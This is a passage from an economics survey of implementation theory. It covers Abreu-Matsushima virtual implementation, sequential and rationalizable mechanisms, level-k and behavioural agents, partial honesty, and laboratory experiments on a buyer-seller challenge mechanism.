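The same argument works for any lottery that gives every option some probability. If an agent maximises expected payoff, their indifference curves among lotteries are parallel straight lines (or planes, with more options). As Palfrey explains, a change in preferences tilts these lines, so the old and new lines cross at every such lottery and a test outcome can be found between them. No veto power also holds automatically, because nobody has a favourite among these lotteries, since an agent would always like to move a little more probability to their best option. Maskin and Sjostrom use these two facts to show that, with three or more agents who are never indifferent among all the options, Maskin's theorem applies to an approximation of any goal that depends only on how agents rank lotteries.

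That last condition is weaker than it may seem, because choices among lotteries reveal something about how strongly agents feel. An agent who ranks the library above the park and the park above the pool may come to like the park almost as much as the library. The ranking stays the same, but the agent will then prefer getting the park for certain to an even chance of the library or the pool. But multiplying all of one agent's payoffs by ten changes no choice among lotteries, so the condition still excludes many utilitarian goals.

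### Many small reports and one small fine

Maskin and Sjostrom's proof uses the canonical mechanism, including its integer game, as a shortcut. Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, avoid such devices. They show that, under very weak conditions and with three or more agents, a finite mechanism can virtually implement any social choice function. They also replace Nash equilibrium with the repeated elimination of strictly dominated strategies. A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy does better whatever the other agents do. Agents discard these strategies, then any that become strictly dominated as a result, and so on.

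In their mechanism, each agent reports their own preferences once and the whole state K times, all in a single message. The outcome is a lottery with three parts:

- With a small probability ε, the designer picks an agent at random and gives an outcome that depends only on that agent's report of their own preferences. The designer chooses these outcomes so that each type of agent strictly prefers the one meant for them.
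- With the much smaller probability ε², the designer rewards a randomly chosen agent for consistency. Agents lose this reward if they contradict the reports of own preferences before anyone else does, or at the same time.
- The remaining probability is split into K equal pieces. If all agents give the same state in their kth report, the kth piece follows the designer's goal for that state.

Lying about one's own preferences risks a loss of order ε for a gain of order ε², so it is strictly dominated when ε is small. Agents therefore report their own preferences truthfully, and their later reports are rewarded for matching these. A lie in one later report affects only one piece of the outcome, so with enough pieces the lost reward outweighs the gain.

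The design also works for the buyer and seller's 14/10 price goal if the court can impose a small fine. Both parties submit everything at once, under these rules:

1. The buyer makes an opening claim that quality is high or low.
2. Each party also fills in 100 numbered reports of the quality, and each pair of reports settles 1% of the price. Two reports of "high" set that part at a rate of 14, and two reports of "low" set it at 10. If the reports differ, the buyer pays at a rate of 15 and the seller receives 9, with the difference going to a third party.
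3. Whoever contradicts the opening claim earliest in the list pays a fine of 0.06. If both do so in the same report, both pay.
4. With probability 5%, the court ignores the reports and tests the opening claim. The buyer gets the good for 12 after claiming "high", and there is no trade after "low". Any fine still applies.

A false opening claim costs the buyer 2 if the test takes place. If quality is high, the buyer misses a gain of 14 − 12 = 2, and if it is low, the buyer overpays by 2. The average cost is 5% of 2, or 0.10, while a false claim can save the buyer at most the fine of 0.06. The first round of elimination therefore removes false opening claims.

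The second round removes lies in report 1. If the other party's report 1 is truthful, a lie only creates a costly disagreement and triggers the fine. If the other party's report 1 is false, matching it improves the liar's price by at most 5 on 1% of the trade, or 0.05, while a truthful report saves 0.06 because the other party then pays the fine alone. Telling the truth is therefore better, whatever the later reports contain.

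Once both parties know that report 1 will be truthful, the same comparison applies to report 2, then to report 3, and so on. After 101 rounds of elimination, only complete honesty is left. The parties trade at the right price with probability 95%, and nobody pays a fine. Random play can't produce a bad equilibrium either, because players never use a strictly dominated strategy with positive probability in equilibrium.

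The fine must be smaller than the average cost of a false opening claim and larger than what a party can gain from one false report. If the court wants to use the test only 1% of the time, a false claim costs just 0.02 on average, so the fine must be below that, say 0.012. The parties then need 500 reports, so that each is worth at most 0.01, and the argument takes 501 rounds. Abreu and Matsushima's method thus needs a far smaller fine than the three-stage mechanism, which required more than 8, but it relies on a long chain of reasoning.

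This approach also avoids the problem that Aghion and colleagues found. Their theorem concerns exact implementation of a goal that is not monotonic, whereas the approximate goal is monotonic. Each comparison in the chain also holds by some margin, so small enough doubts about quality do not reverse it. The doubts must be smaller when the chain is longer, because each party relies on more layers of beliefs about the other.

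### The dispute over long chains

In *A Note on Abreu-Matsushima Mechanisms*, Glazer and Rosenthal (1992) doubted that people would follow such a chain to its end. Their example is a game in which two players each choose A or B. In *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction*, Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002) use a version in which both players get 200 if they both choose B, 100 if they both choose A, and nothing if they differ. The designer wants them to choose A.

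Suppose the designer splits the game into 100 choices, each worth a hundredth of these payoffs, and fines whoever chooses B earliest 2.50. A player who expects the other to start with B loses 2 by starting with A, but avoids the fine. Starting with B is therefore strictly dominated, and 100 rounds of elimination lead both players to choose A throughout, so each gets 100. If both always chose B, each would get 197.50 after the fine.

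Sefton and Yavaş (1996) report in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms* that Glazer and Rosenthal suspected players "would abandon the logic of iterated dominance in favor of the focal point". The first step gains a player only 0.50 and starts a line of reasoning that leaves both players much worse off. The last step also requires each player to be sure that the other is rational, that the other is sure of this, and so on through about a hundred levels.

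In *A response to Glazer and Rosenthal*, Abreu and Matsushima (1992) replied that this kind of iterative reasoning is already accepted in decision theory. They also argued that well-known paradoxes about common knowledge of rationality do not apply here. Those paradoxes arise when a player sees an opponent move irrationally and must decide what to expect next, but in a simultaneous mechanism nobody sees a move before choosing. Sefton and Yavaş quote Abreu and Matsushima's "gut instinct" that the mechanism would "not fare poorly" in a careful experiment, and later ran such experiments.

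This reply addresses the paradoxes but not the length of the chain. If the buyer and seller carried out only four rounds, the opening claim and the first three reports would be truthful, which would settle only 3% of the price. Splitting the game into more reports makes a small fine sufficient in theory, but four rounds then settle even less of the price. A larger fine shortens the chain, but the mechanism's main attraction is that the fine is small.

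Glazer and Rosenthal's example is an unusually hard case for the mechanism, because both players prefer the outcome the designer wants to prevent. In the price example, by contrast, the seller would lose if both reported "low" and so has a reason to resist it. Sefton and Yavaş also describe the A-or-B game as a very special problem, and they study another game in which the designer wants the outcome that is better for both players.

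### A sequential version

In *Virtual Implementation In Backwards Induction*, Glazer and Perry (1994) modify the mechanism so that players take turns and see all earlier choices. They show that a sequential mechanism of this kind, which players can solve by backward induction, can virtually implement any social choice function that the original mechanism can.

Suppose each player in the A-or-B game makes ten choices, with player 1 going first each time, and the fine of 50 falls on whoever chooses B last. If player 1 has just chosen B on the tenth turn, player 2 gives up a payoff of 20 by choosing A but leaves player 1 with the fine. If player 1 has just chosen A, player 2 earns 10 by also choosing A, and doing so cannot add to the fine. Player 2 therefore chooses A in both cases.

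Player 1 foresees this at the previous move. Choosing B would earn nothing and trigger the fine, so player 1 also chooses A. The same reasoning applies to each earlier choice, back to the first of the 20.

Katok and colleagues cite Glazer and Rubinstein's argument that a sequential game can be easier to solve, because players can tell from the order of moves which comparison to make first. But when players take turns, part of Abreu and Matsushima's defence no longer holds. If player 1 has chosen B nine times in a row, player 2 has good reason to doubt that player 1 is following backward induction, yet the solution requires player 2 to expect A at the next move. Katok and colleagues also cite Rosenthal's warning that the effects of small mistakes can build up in games with many stages.

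### Exact implementation without correct forecasts

Repeated elimination can also lead to exact implementation. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about the others' play, where that belief allows only strategies that are themselves best replies to such beliefs, and so on. Xiong (2023) explains in *Rationalizable implementation of social choice functions* that rationalizability, like Nash equilibrium, assumes agents choose best replies to their beliefs, but it doesn't assume those beliefs are correct.

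Bergemann, Morris and Tercieux (2011) found in *Rationalizable implementation* that a goal must then satisfy a strict form of Maskin monotonicity. The whistle-blower must strictly prefer the desired outcome to the test outcome when the report is true. If the whistle-blower were indifferent, challenging a true report could also be a best reply. In the price example, cancelling the trade was a test for a false report of "high", but it left a buyer with a high-quality good indifferent. Charging the buyer 1 for cancelling makes the preference strict. Cancelling then gives the buyer −1, compared with 0 from trading if quality is high and −4 if it is low.

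Strict monotonicity is also sufficient if the goal chooses a different outcome in every state and never chooses an outcome that is the worst possible for some agent. Xiong shows how to do without both conditions. If the goal gives an agent their worst outcome in some state, the designer should ignore that agent in that state, because no worse outcome is available to deter them from making a false challenge. But the designer doesn't know the state, and so doesn't know whom to ignore. For example, with four agents, the designer might accept state 1 if agents 1, 2 and 3 report it, but accept state 2 if agents 1, 2 and 4 report it.

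The mechanism of Bergemann and colleagues still uses whole numbers without an upper limit. An agent who breaks the agreement names an outcome and a number n, and gets that outcome with probability (n − 1)/n and something worse otherwise. A higher number is always better, so no such message is a best reply. This rules out disagreement in the same way as an integer game, and Jackson's objection to integer games applies too.

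### A finite mechanism for monotonic goals

*Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima* (Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2022) shows that designers who can use lotteries and payments don't need the integer game. They can use a finite mechanism to implement a social choice function exactly in Nash equilibrium, including mixed-strategy equilibria, if and only if the function is Maskin monotonic. This works with as few as two agents, and nobody pays anything in equilibrium.

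Each agent reports their own preferences and, separately, the whole state. The designer picks two agents at random, i and j, and compares i's report of the state with j's report of their own preferences. If those preferences would make j a whistle-blower against i's report, the designer treats this as a challenge. There are then two main cases:

- If i and j report the same state and j does not challenge it, the designer carries out the goal for that state.
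- If they disagree or j challenges, the designer usually carries out the test outcome, or the goal for i's report if there is no challenge. With a small probability, the designer instead runs a lottery based on what i or j said about their own preferences. Honesty is strictly best in this lottery.

Payments link the two kinds of report. If i and j disagree about j's preferences when they report the state, j pays i if i's version matches j's separate report of those preferences, and both pay the designer if it doesn't. These payments are larger than anything an agent could gain by changing the outcome.

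The monotonic committee goal selects the pool in state 1 and the library in state 2. If the true state is 2 but all three members report state 1, an honest report of Carla's own ranking counts as a challenge. When the official picks her as j, she nearly always gets the library, which she prefers to the pool, so she has a reason to be honest. Ana and Ben can then gain a payment by reporting her ranking correctly, so the false agreement does not last.

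The general proof works the same way. In equilibrium, an agent lies about their own preferences only if that report never affects the outcome, which means that the reports of the state agree and nobody challenges. If someone challenges an agreed report, everyone's report of their own preferences can affect the outcome, so everyone reports those preferences honestly. The payments then make the reports of the state honest too, but nobody can challenge a true report, so this case can't be an equilibrium. In the only equilibria left, the reports of the state agree and nobody challenges, and monotonicity ensures that these equilibria give the right outcome.

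This result requires lotteries and payments. Chen and colleagues recall Jackson's example of a monotonic goal for which every finite mechanism without them has either a wrong equilibrium or no suitable honest one. The payments can be arbitrarily small if there are at least three agents and the goal is monotonic even without payments. The mechanism also works when information is slightly perturbed. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* implements the same class of goals in correlated equilibrium, which matters for agents who learn by simple rules.

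This mechanism still cannot achieve the 14/10 price goal because the goal is not monotonic. In *Exact Implementation*, Abreu and Matsushima (1994) show that with three or more agents and arbitrarily small fines, a designer can implement any social choice function exactly by repeatedly eliminating weakly dominated strategies, the kind that Jackson assumed agents avoid. But weak dominance can depend on an agent being certain of the facts, as in Chung and Ely's example. A designer with a non-monotonic goal must therefore give up either exactness or robustness to small doubts.

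| Theory of behaviour | What a designer can implement | What agents must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant strategies | Strategy-proof functions, exactly | Their own best report, without predicting the others |
| Nash equilibrium | Monotonic functions, exactly; a finite mechanism is enough with lotteries and payments | A best reply to a correct forecast of the others' messages |
| Correlated equilibrium, with lotteries and payments | Monotonic functions, exactly | A best reply, given what their own part reveals about the others' |
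| Rationalizability | Strictly monotonic functions, exactly, under the two further conditions above | What others might sensibly do, at every level of reasoning |
| Subgame-perfect equilibrium | Almost any function, exactly, if money is available | Backward induction, including moves that nobody makes in equilibrium |
| Repeated elimination of weakly dominated strategies | Any function, exactly, with three or more agents and small fines | Many rounds of elimination, some of which rely on certainty about the facts |
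| Repeated elimination of strictly dominated strategies | Almost any function, approximately | Many rounds of elimination, with more rounds for smaller fines |
| Backward induction in Glazer and Perry's mechanism | Almost any function, approximately | A long chain of moves, starting from the last |

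## Agents who reason imperfectly or have other motives

In the three-stage mechanism for the 14/10 price goal, a challenged buyer only has to compare two payoffs. Before that stage, the seller has to predict how the buyer will respond to a challenge, and the buyer has to predict whether the seller will challenge a lie. Subgame perfection assumes that both predictions are certain and correct. The mechanism can work with less certainty, and we can calculate how much is required.

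### How sure each party must be

When quality is high, the seller gains by challenging a report of "low" only if the buyer will accept the offer with a probability of at least 12/17 (about 71%).

Now suppose the buyer expects the seller to challenge a lie with probability c. Lying gives the buyer 4(1 − c) − c on average, and honesty gives 0. The buyer therefore prefers honesty only if 5c ≥ 4, so a challenge must seem at least 80% likely.

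The second threshold depends on the first. A buyer may know that they would accept the offer, but this deters a lie only if the seller expects it too. The buyer has to be at least 80% sure that the seller is at least 71% sure that the buyer would accept.

With a fine of F, the seller's threshold is (F + 3)/(2F − 1) and the buyer's is 4/(F − 4). A larger fine lowers both, but it also makes a wrongful challenge more costly for an honest buyer. If quality is low, an honest buyer who faces a challenge ends up with 5 − F, while falsely saying "high" costs only 4. The last column shows how likely a wrongful challenge must be before the buyer would rather say "high".

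| Fine | Seller must expect acceptance with probability | Buyer must expect a challenge to a lie with probability | Honest buyer gives in if a wrongful challenge is likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 71% | 80% | never gives in |
| 19 | 59% | 27% | 29% |
| 49 | 54% | 9% | 9% |

The seller's threshold never falls as low as one half, because the fine is both the reward for a successful challenge and the penalty for a failed one. The buyer's threshold falls quickly, and with a fine of 49, a 9% risk of a wrongful challenge is enough to make an honest buyer overpay. The calculations also assume that the buyer cares only about money. A resentful buyer might refuse the offer to punish the seller, as laboratory subjects sometimes do.

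### What an agent makes of a surprising move

In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, a buyer with a high-quality good never says "low". A seller who was certain of this and then hears "low" cannot update their beliefs by the usual rules of probability, because they had given the event no chance of happening. Müller (2018), in *Robust Implementation in Weakly Perfect Bayesian Strategies*, points out that subgame perfection contains a hidden assumption about how agents revise their beliefs at such moments. There are at least three possibilities:

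- Under initial rationalizability, agents start out certain that the others are rational, that the others are certain of this too, and so on. After a surprise, they may believe anything that fits what they have seen, including that the other agent is irrational.
- Under backward induction, agents treat the surprise as a slip and expect rational play from then on.
- Under forward induction, agents treat the surprise as deliberate if any rational plan could have led to it, and use it to infer what the other agent knows and will do next. Strong rationalizability is the formal version of this idea.

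Initial rationalizability is too weak to rule out lying in the price mechanism. A seller who was certain of the buyer's honesty may conclude, on hearing "low", that the buyer is irrational and would refuse the offer, and so leave the lie unchallenged. A buyer who expects this reaction gains by lying, so trade at 10 is possible even though both started out certain that the other was rational.

Under backward induction, the seller assumes that the buyer made a mistake and will accept the offer, so the seller challenges. Under forward induction, the seller looks for a rational explanation and concludes that the buyer hoped to escape a challenge. Such a buyer would also accept the offer, so the seller again challenges. In both cases, the buyer foresees the challenge and says "high". Battigalli and Catonini (2026), in *Monotonicity and Robust Implementation Under Forward-Induction Reasoning*,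 note that the two kinds of induction lead to the same path of play in almost all finite games where players know each other's preferences and see every move.

The difference matters when agents have private information, because a deliberate move can reveal it. In one of Battigalli and Catonini's examples, Ann, Bob and Cora bid for a good. Each is a high type (1) or a low type (0), and each values the good at their own type plus two thirds of the others' types. The designer wants to give it to a randomly chosen high type and collect 90% of what it is worth to the high types on average. The mechanism has to work whatever the bidders believe about each other's types. With values this interdependent, no simultaneous mechanism can even approximate a goal that depends on types.

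In the sequential mechanism, Ann, Bob and Cora report their types in turn. If Ann says "high", Bob has a third option, a 2% chance of getting the good at a discount. Without this option, a high-type Bob might be afraid to say "high", because if Ann is lying and Cora is a low type, he would pay 0.75 for an even chance of a good worth 1. The third option costs him 0.015 in that case and is worth 0.02, so he always prefers it to saying "low".

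A low-type Ann would gain from saying "high" only if Bob and Cora were both high types who said "low". Since a high-type Bob will not say "low", she tells the truth. The others can then infer that Ann is a high type if she says "high", which makes it safe for a high-type Bob to say "high" too. A few more steps of this kind lead everyone to tell the truth. Nobody chooses the third option in the end, so it works like an off-path threat.

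*Robust virtual implementation under common strong belief in rationality* (Müller, 2016) proved a much more general result. If agents reason by forward induction, sequential mechanisms can approximate any ex-post incentive compatible goal in almost every auction setting, however strongly the bidders' values depend on each other. A goal is ex-post incentive compatible if each agent does best by being honest when the others are honest, even after learning the others' types.

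Müller's result left open what happens when agents have particular beliefs about each other's types. Under forward induction, such beliefs can do more than narrow the predictions, because they can change how an agent interprets an unexpected move. Battigalli and Catonini give an example where a player's planned response to an unused message switches from one action to another once the player is initially certain of the sender's type. They prove that this affects only planned responses to moves that nobody makes. Every path that play can take with the extra beliefs is also possible without them, so the mechanism still gives the right outcome.

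The theorem covers initial beliefs about types, but not expectations about behaviour. For example, a social norm against challenging people could still change the outcome. The theorem also doesn't make the 14/10 price goal achievable when quality is the buyer's private information. A buyer with a high-quality good would gain 4 by reporting "low", so the goal is not ex-post incentive compatible.

Even without any assumption about how agents react to surprises, a designer can do somewhat more with sequential mechanisms than with simultaneous ones. Müller (2018) shows that the goal must then be ex-post incentive compatible and satisfy dynamic robust monotonicity, a weaker condition than the corresponding one for simultaneous mechanisms. These two requirements are also sufficient under one further mild condition.

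### Agents who think only a few steps ahead

Forward and backward induction both require agents to reason about each other's reasoning, possibly at many levels. Level-k theory instead assumes that each agent thinks the others reason one step less than it does. A level-0 agent acts on instinct, for example by choosing at random or telling the truth, and this assumed behaviour is called the anchor. A level-1 agent gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 agent to level 1, and so on.

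Suppose quality is high in the price mechanism and the anchor is random choice. A level-1 seller thinks the buyer would accept the offer half the time, which is below the 71% threshold, so the seller never challenges. A level-1 buyer thinks the seller challenges half the time, which is below the 80% threshold, so the buyer lies. A level-2 buyer expects no challenge and also lies. A level-2 seller challenges, expecting the buyer to lie and then accept the offer. A level-3 buyer is the first to expect this challenge and tell the truth.

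A fine above 12 would make the level-1 buyer honest, because it would put the buyer's threshold below one half. But the seller's threshold stays above one half however large the fine is, so a level-1 seller would still never challenge, and a slightly more sophisticated level-2 buyer would still lie.

De Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2019), in *Level-k Mechanism Design*, ask what any mechanism could achieve with such agents when each knows only their own type. They require the right outcome for every combination of levels from 1 up to some limit of at least 2. Their condition is a slightly stricter form of Bayesian incentive compatibility. When the others are honest, an agent must do at least as well on average by telling the truth as by imitating another type, and strictly better if the imitation could ever change the outcome.

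The proof that incentive compatibility is necessary is short. A level-2 agent gives a best reply to level-1 agents. Since the mechanism gives the right outcome for every combination of levels, this reply produces the outcome meant for the agent's true type. Acting like another type would produce the outcome meant for that type, and the agent can't gain from doing so because its reply was already a best one, so incentive compatibility holds. The condition is also sufficient if the designer asks agents for their types and the anchor is honesty.

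This condition does not include Maskin monotonicity, which prevents self-fulfilling lies, where everyone lies because everyone else does. In level-k theory, beliefs start from the anchor, so such lies cannot arise if the anchor is honest.

Agents' mistaken beliefs might seem to let a designer escape incentive compatibility. De Clippel and colleagues discuss an example from Vincent Crawford, a double auction in which the price is halfway between the bid and the asking price, and the buyer's valuation and the seller's cost are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the anchor is random, a level-1 buyer with valuation v bids 2v/3, and a level-1 seller with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 1/3. A buyer who values the good at 0.5 therefore bids 1/3 and almost never trades. If she bid 0.5, as a buyer with a valuation of 0.75 does, she would trade profitably with any seller whose cost was below 1/4.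 She doesn't because she thinks the seller's asking price is random.

This outcome is not incentive compatible, but it depends on everyone being at level 1. A level-2 buyer with the same valuation bids 4/9 instead of 1/3, so the outcome depends on how deeply people reason as well as on their preferences. *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (2023) likewise attributes Crawford's more permissive results to the absence of level-2 players.

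The choice of anchor also matters. Suppose two people each privately observe a or b, and both want outcome x if their observations match and y if they differ. Honest reporting would serve them both, but a level-1 agent who thinks the other reports at random expects an even chance of x from either report, and so has no reason to be honest. De Clippel and colleagues show that no other mechanism solves this if the anchor doesn't depend on what people observed. They caution that anchors may differ from one mechanism to another, which makes the necessary condition more reliable than the sufficient ones.

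A 2016 result by Saran covers agents who all know the state. If the outcome must be right for every possible anchor, and one agent's possible preferences don't depend on another's, the goal must be strategy-proof and meet further conditions. Limited reasoning is very restrictive in this respect, but it makes small modelling mistakes easier to handle. In *Continuous level-k mechanism design*, de Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2023) find that robustness to such mistakes requires almost nothing extra in level-k theory, while it is very demanding in equilibrium theory.

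### Agents whose choices are inconsistent

Level-k agents may misjudge others, but their own choices still follow a fixed ranking of outcomes. De Clippel (2014), in *Behavioral Implementation*, drops this assumption. This allows for choices that show, for example, the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better option more appealing.

Maskin's necessity proof needs only a small change to cover such agents. If everyone else's messages are fixed, a mechanism gives agent i a menu of outcomes to choose from. The condition, known as consistency, requires menus O_i(θ) that all contain f(θ) and have two properties:

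- In state θ, every agent i is willing to choose f(θ) from O_i(θ).
- If f(θ′) differs from f(θ), then in state θ′ at least one agent is not willing to choose f(θ) from O_i(θ).

When an agent's choices follow a ranking, the largest possible menu is the set of outcomes the agent likes no better than f(θ), and the condition becomes Maskin monotonicity.

Suppose an employee can join a cautious pension fund, a growth fund, or a more expensive version of the growth fund. In state 1, she always chooses the cautious fund. In state 2, she chooses it over either alternative alone, but picks the cheaper growth fund when all three are available, because the expensive version makes the cheaper one seem like good value. The goal is for her to get the cautious fund in state 1 and the cheaper growth fund in state 2. Her choice between the cautious fund and a single alternative doesn't reveal the state, but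 her choice from all three funds does.

The same effect can make a mechanism fail even though it works for consistent agents. Suppose the goal in state 2 is the cautious fund. The canonical mechanism would let the employee request any option she likes no better than that fund in a direct comparison, which includes both growth funds. Given all three options, she would request the cheaper growth fund, so honest reporting would no longer be an equilibrium. Adding unattractive options is harmless when agents are consistent, but here the designer has to predict what the employee will choose from the whole menu.

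In a later paper, also titled *Behavioral Implementation*, Barlo and Dalkıran extend the approach to agents with private information, including agents with status quo bias or cyclic preferences. Novikov still lists a systematic theory of what designers can implement with such agents among the field's main unsolved problems.

### Faulty agents

In 2002, Kfir Eliaz proposed a theory in which up to k agents may do anything. They may have misunderstood the rules or made a mistake, and neither the designer nor the other agents know who they are. Each remaining agent's strategy must be a best reply, and the outcome must be right, whatever the faulty agents do.

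Eliaz replaced Maskin monotonicity with k-monotonicity, where k is the largest number of agents who may be faulty. It requires at least k + 1 potential whistle-blowers whenever the desired outcome changes between two states, so that at least one of them is not faulty. Together with no veto power, k-monotonicity is sufficient for implementation when k is less than n/2 − 1, where n is the number of agents. Under that bound, a majority still sends the same message when k agents are faulty and one more dissents, so the designer can tell what the group agreed on.

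The committee's goal of choosing the pool in state 1 and the library in state 2 satisfied Maskin monotonicity, but only Carla's ranking changed between the states. If the others falsely report state 1 in state 2 and a confused Carla does the same, nobody else has a reason to object, so the goal fails the test even for k = 1. It would pass if a second member also came to prefer the library to the pool. Tolerating one faulty agent in this way also requires at least five agents, so the approach doesn't work for the buyer and seller.

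### A slight taste for honesty

The agents discussed so far care only about the outcome. Hitoshi Matsushima in 2008, and Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen in 2012, studied agents who also have a slight preference for telling the truth. Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026), in *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, describe these partially honest agents as lying only when the truth would conflict with their material interests.

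Dutta and Sen showed that if there are three or more agents and at least one is partially honest, a designer can fully implement any goal that satisfies no veto power. The goal need not be monotonic, and the designer doesn't need to know which agents are partially honest.

The committee goal that failed monotonicity was to choose the park in state 1 and the library in state 2. Suppose the designer uses the canonical mechanism but always ignores a lone dissenter. The true state is 2, everyone reports state 1, and Ben, whose favourite is the park, is partially honest. Ben can't change the outcome alone, and he slightly prefers to tell the truth when lying gains him nothing, so he would report state 2 instead. The false agreement is therefore not an equilibrium.

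If Ben now dissents while the other two keep lying, Ana or Carla can dissent as well, start an integer game, and win the library, so this is not an equilibrium either. Honest agreement is stable, because a lone liar would not change the outcome either. Breaking up a false agreement here takes only someone who loses nothing by being honest, whereas Maskin's theorem requires a whistle-blower who gains from a different outcome.

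This is also the weak point of the result. Suppose Ben values honesty at 0.01, the park at 2 and the library at 0. He does better to lie if he thinks there is more than a 0.5% chance that his dissent will replace the park with the library. Nash equilibrium rules this out by assuming that he knows exactly what the others will report. The mechanism also relies on an integer game. With only two agents, any dissent can affect the outcome. If the buyer and seller have both reported "low" and disagreement cancels the trade, a slight taste for honesty won't make up for the 4 the buyer loses by telling the truth, or the 10 the seller loses.

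### Strategic altruism

Savva and colleagues find that one kind of altruism makes agents harder to work with. They model it with the Berge equilibrium, which Claude Berge introduced in 1957. In a Berge equilibrium, no agent's opponents can make that agent better off by changing their own messages, even together. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both lose if both defect, this leads to cooperation.

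Berge equilibrium is, however, a very restrictive basis for designing rules. Savva and colleagues prove that every goal a designer can fully implement in Berge equilibrium can also be implemented in Nash equilibrium, but not the other way round. They also show that if agents may have any strict ranking of the outcomes, an implementable goal that never picks an outcome when there is another that everyone prefers must be dictatorial. This holds for any number of agents, whereas Hurwicz and Schmeidler's similar result for Nash equilibrium applies only to two.

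Their king-maker example shows why. Agent 1 names one of the others as king, and the king chooses the outcome. With three or more self-interested agents, this implements the goal of accepting any outcome that someone other than agent 1 ranks first. Now suppose there are three altruistic agents with these rankings:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|
| a | a | b |
| c | b | c |
| b | c | a |

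The goal accepts both a and b, so any mechanism that fully implements it must have a Berge equilibrium for each. In the equilibrium that gives b, the other two agents cannot bring about anything agent 1 likes better than b, given agent 1's message. Since b is agent 1's worst outcome, this message must lead to b whatever the others send. Similarly, a is agent 3's worst outcome, so agent 3's message in the equilibrium that gives a must always lead to a. But agents 1 and 3 can send these messages at the same time, and the mechanism cannot give both outcomes.

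This conflict would not arise if the designer could threaten an outcome that everyone dislikes, such as taking money from all three agents, because the mechanism could impose that outcome when the messages clash. The dictatorship theorem therefore does not carry over directly to contracts with fines. It also has little bearing on agents who care about other people's welfare. Such agents still choose what they prefer, all things considered, so the usual Nash analysis applies to them. Savva and colleagues cite work by Kucuksenel showing that more of this ordinary altruism can bring the provision of public goods closer to the efficient level.

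## Laboratory tests with human subjects

Economists have paid people to play several of these mechanisms in the laboratory. The earliest tests described here used the Abreu-Matsushima mechanism, which relies on many small reports and one small fine. In 1996, Sefton and Yavaş compared versions with 4, 8 and 12 stages. The 8- and 12-stage versions performed worse than the 4-stage version, even though only the longer two gave players the right incentives. In 2002, Katok and colleagues tested simultaneous and sequential versions and concluded that people carry out only a few rounds of elimination or steps of backward induction.

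These failures come from limited reasoning, and they fit Glazer and Rosenthal's prediction better than Abreu and Matsushima's. Because of them, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues chose a mechanism that requires only two steps of backward induction, a three-stage mechanism of the Moore-Repullo type, for their experiment in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (2018).

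### Buyers who expect a challenge to the truth

The main experiment took place in 2009 with 348 students at the University of Melbourne. Each student was either a buyer or a seller throughout and played 20 rounds, changing partners every round. The good was worth 70 or 20 to the buyer with equal probability, and in ten of the rounds both parties knew which. The rules were as follows:

1. The buyer says "high" or "low". If the seller doesn't challenge this, they trade at 35 after "high" and at 10 after "low". An honest report therefore splits the surplus equally.
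2. If the seller challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 25 and can then buy the good for 75 after "high" or for 25 after "low".
3. If the buyer buys, the seller receives both the price and the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays 25 and nobody gets the good.

| How the round ends | Payoffs if the good is worth 70 | Payoffs if the good is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| "High", no challenge | buyer 35, seller 35 | buyer −15, seller 35 |
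| "High", challenge, buyer buys at 75 | buyer −30, seller 100 | buyer −80, seller 100 |
| "Low", no challenge | buyer 60, seller 10 | buyer 10, seller 10 |
| "Low", challenge, buyer buys at 25 | buyer 20, seller 50 | buyer −30, seller 50 |
| Any challenge, buyer refuses | buyer −25, seller −25 | buyer −25, seller −25 |

In this version, unlike the one for the 14/10 price, the seller can also challenge "high". A seller who expects a rational reply would never do so, because no buyer should pay 75 for a good worth at most 70. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the buyer tells the truth and the seller doesn't challenge.

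The last two stages went almost as predicted. Sellers challenged 93% of lies about a good worth 70, and only 4% of truthful reports of "high". Buyers accepted more than 90% of the offers that followed a lie. Buyers with a good worth 70 still said "low" 31% of the time. This rate fell with practice, but only to about 25% in the last four rounds.

Given what sellers actually did, these lies cost money. At the observed rates of challenge, honesty was worth about 32.5 on average to a buyer with a valuable good, and a lie was worth about 22.6. But a lie also works as insurance. Suppose the buyer is certain that the seller will challenge a lie, and thinks the seller will challenge the truth with probability r. Lying then yields 20 for certain. Honesty yields

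35(1 − r) − 25r = 35 − 60r,

which is less than 20 if r is more than 25%.

A buyer who thinks a lie might go unchallenged will lie at a lower perceived risk of a wrongful challenge, r. If the seller challenges a lie with probability c, lying yields 60 − 40c on average, which is more than truth-telling yields when r > (40c − 25)/60. For a buyer who puts c at 80%, the threshold for r is about 12%. If c is below 62.5%, lying is more profitable even for a buyer who sees no risk of a wrongful challenge.

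To measure what buyers believed, Aghion and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment of 30 or 40 rounds with 90 subjects, in which buyers could earn money by stating their beliefs accurately. On average, buyers put the chance of a challenge at 30% after a truthful "high" and 59% after a lie, when the true rates were 9% and 85%. These average beliefs imply an expected payoff of 16.8 from honesty and 36.5 from lying, whereas the true rates imply 29.5 from honesty and 26 from lying.

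The buyers misjudged the sellers, but most of their lies made sense given what they believed. Their stated beliefs implied that lying would earn them more in 79% of the cases in which they lied, but also in 73% of the cases in which they told the truth. Much of the honesty therefore seems to have come from the buyers' wish to be honest rather than from the mechanism's incentives. This wish is stronger than the slight taste for honesty that Dutta and Sen assumed, since their agents never give up money to tell the truth. The 73% may be somewhat too high, because the correct beliefs are close to 0 and 100%, where errors in stating them tend to be toward the middle.

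The mistaken beliefs also lasted. A buyer who always lies never finds out how sellers treat an honest report of "high". In the follow-up experiment, 27% of buyers lied in each of the last ten rounds and in at least 90% of rounds overall. These buyers told 64% of all lies. There was no sign that lying would die out even after 30 or 40 rounds.

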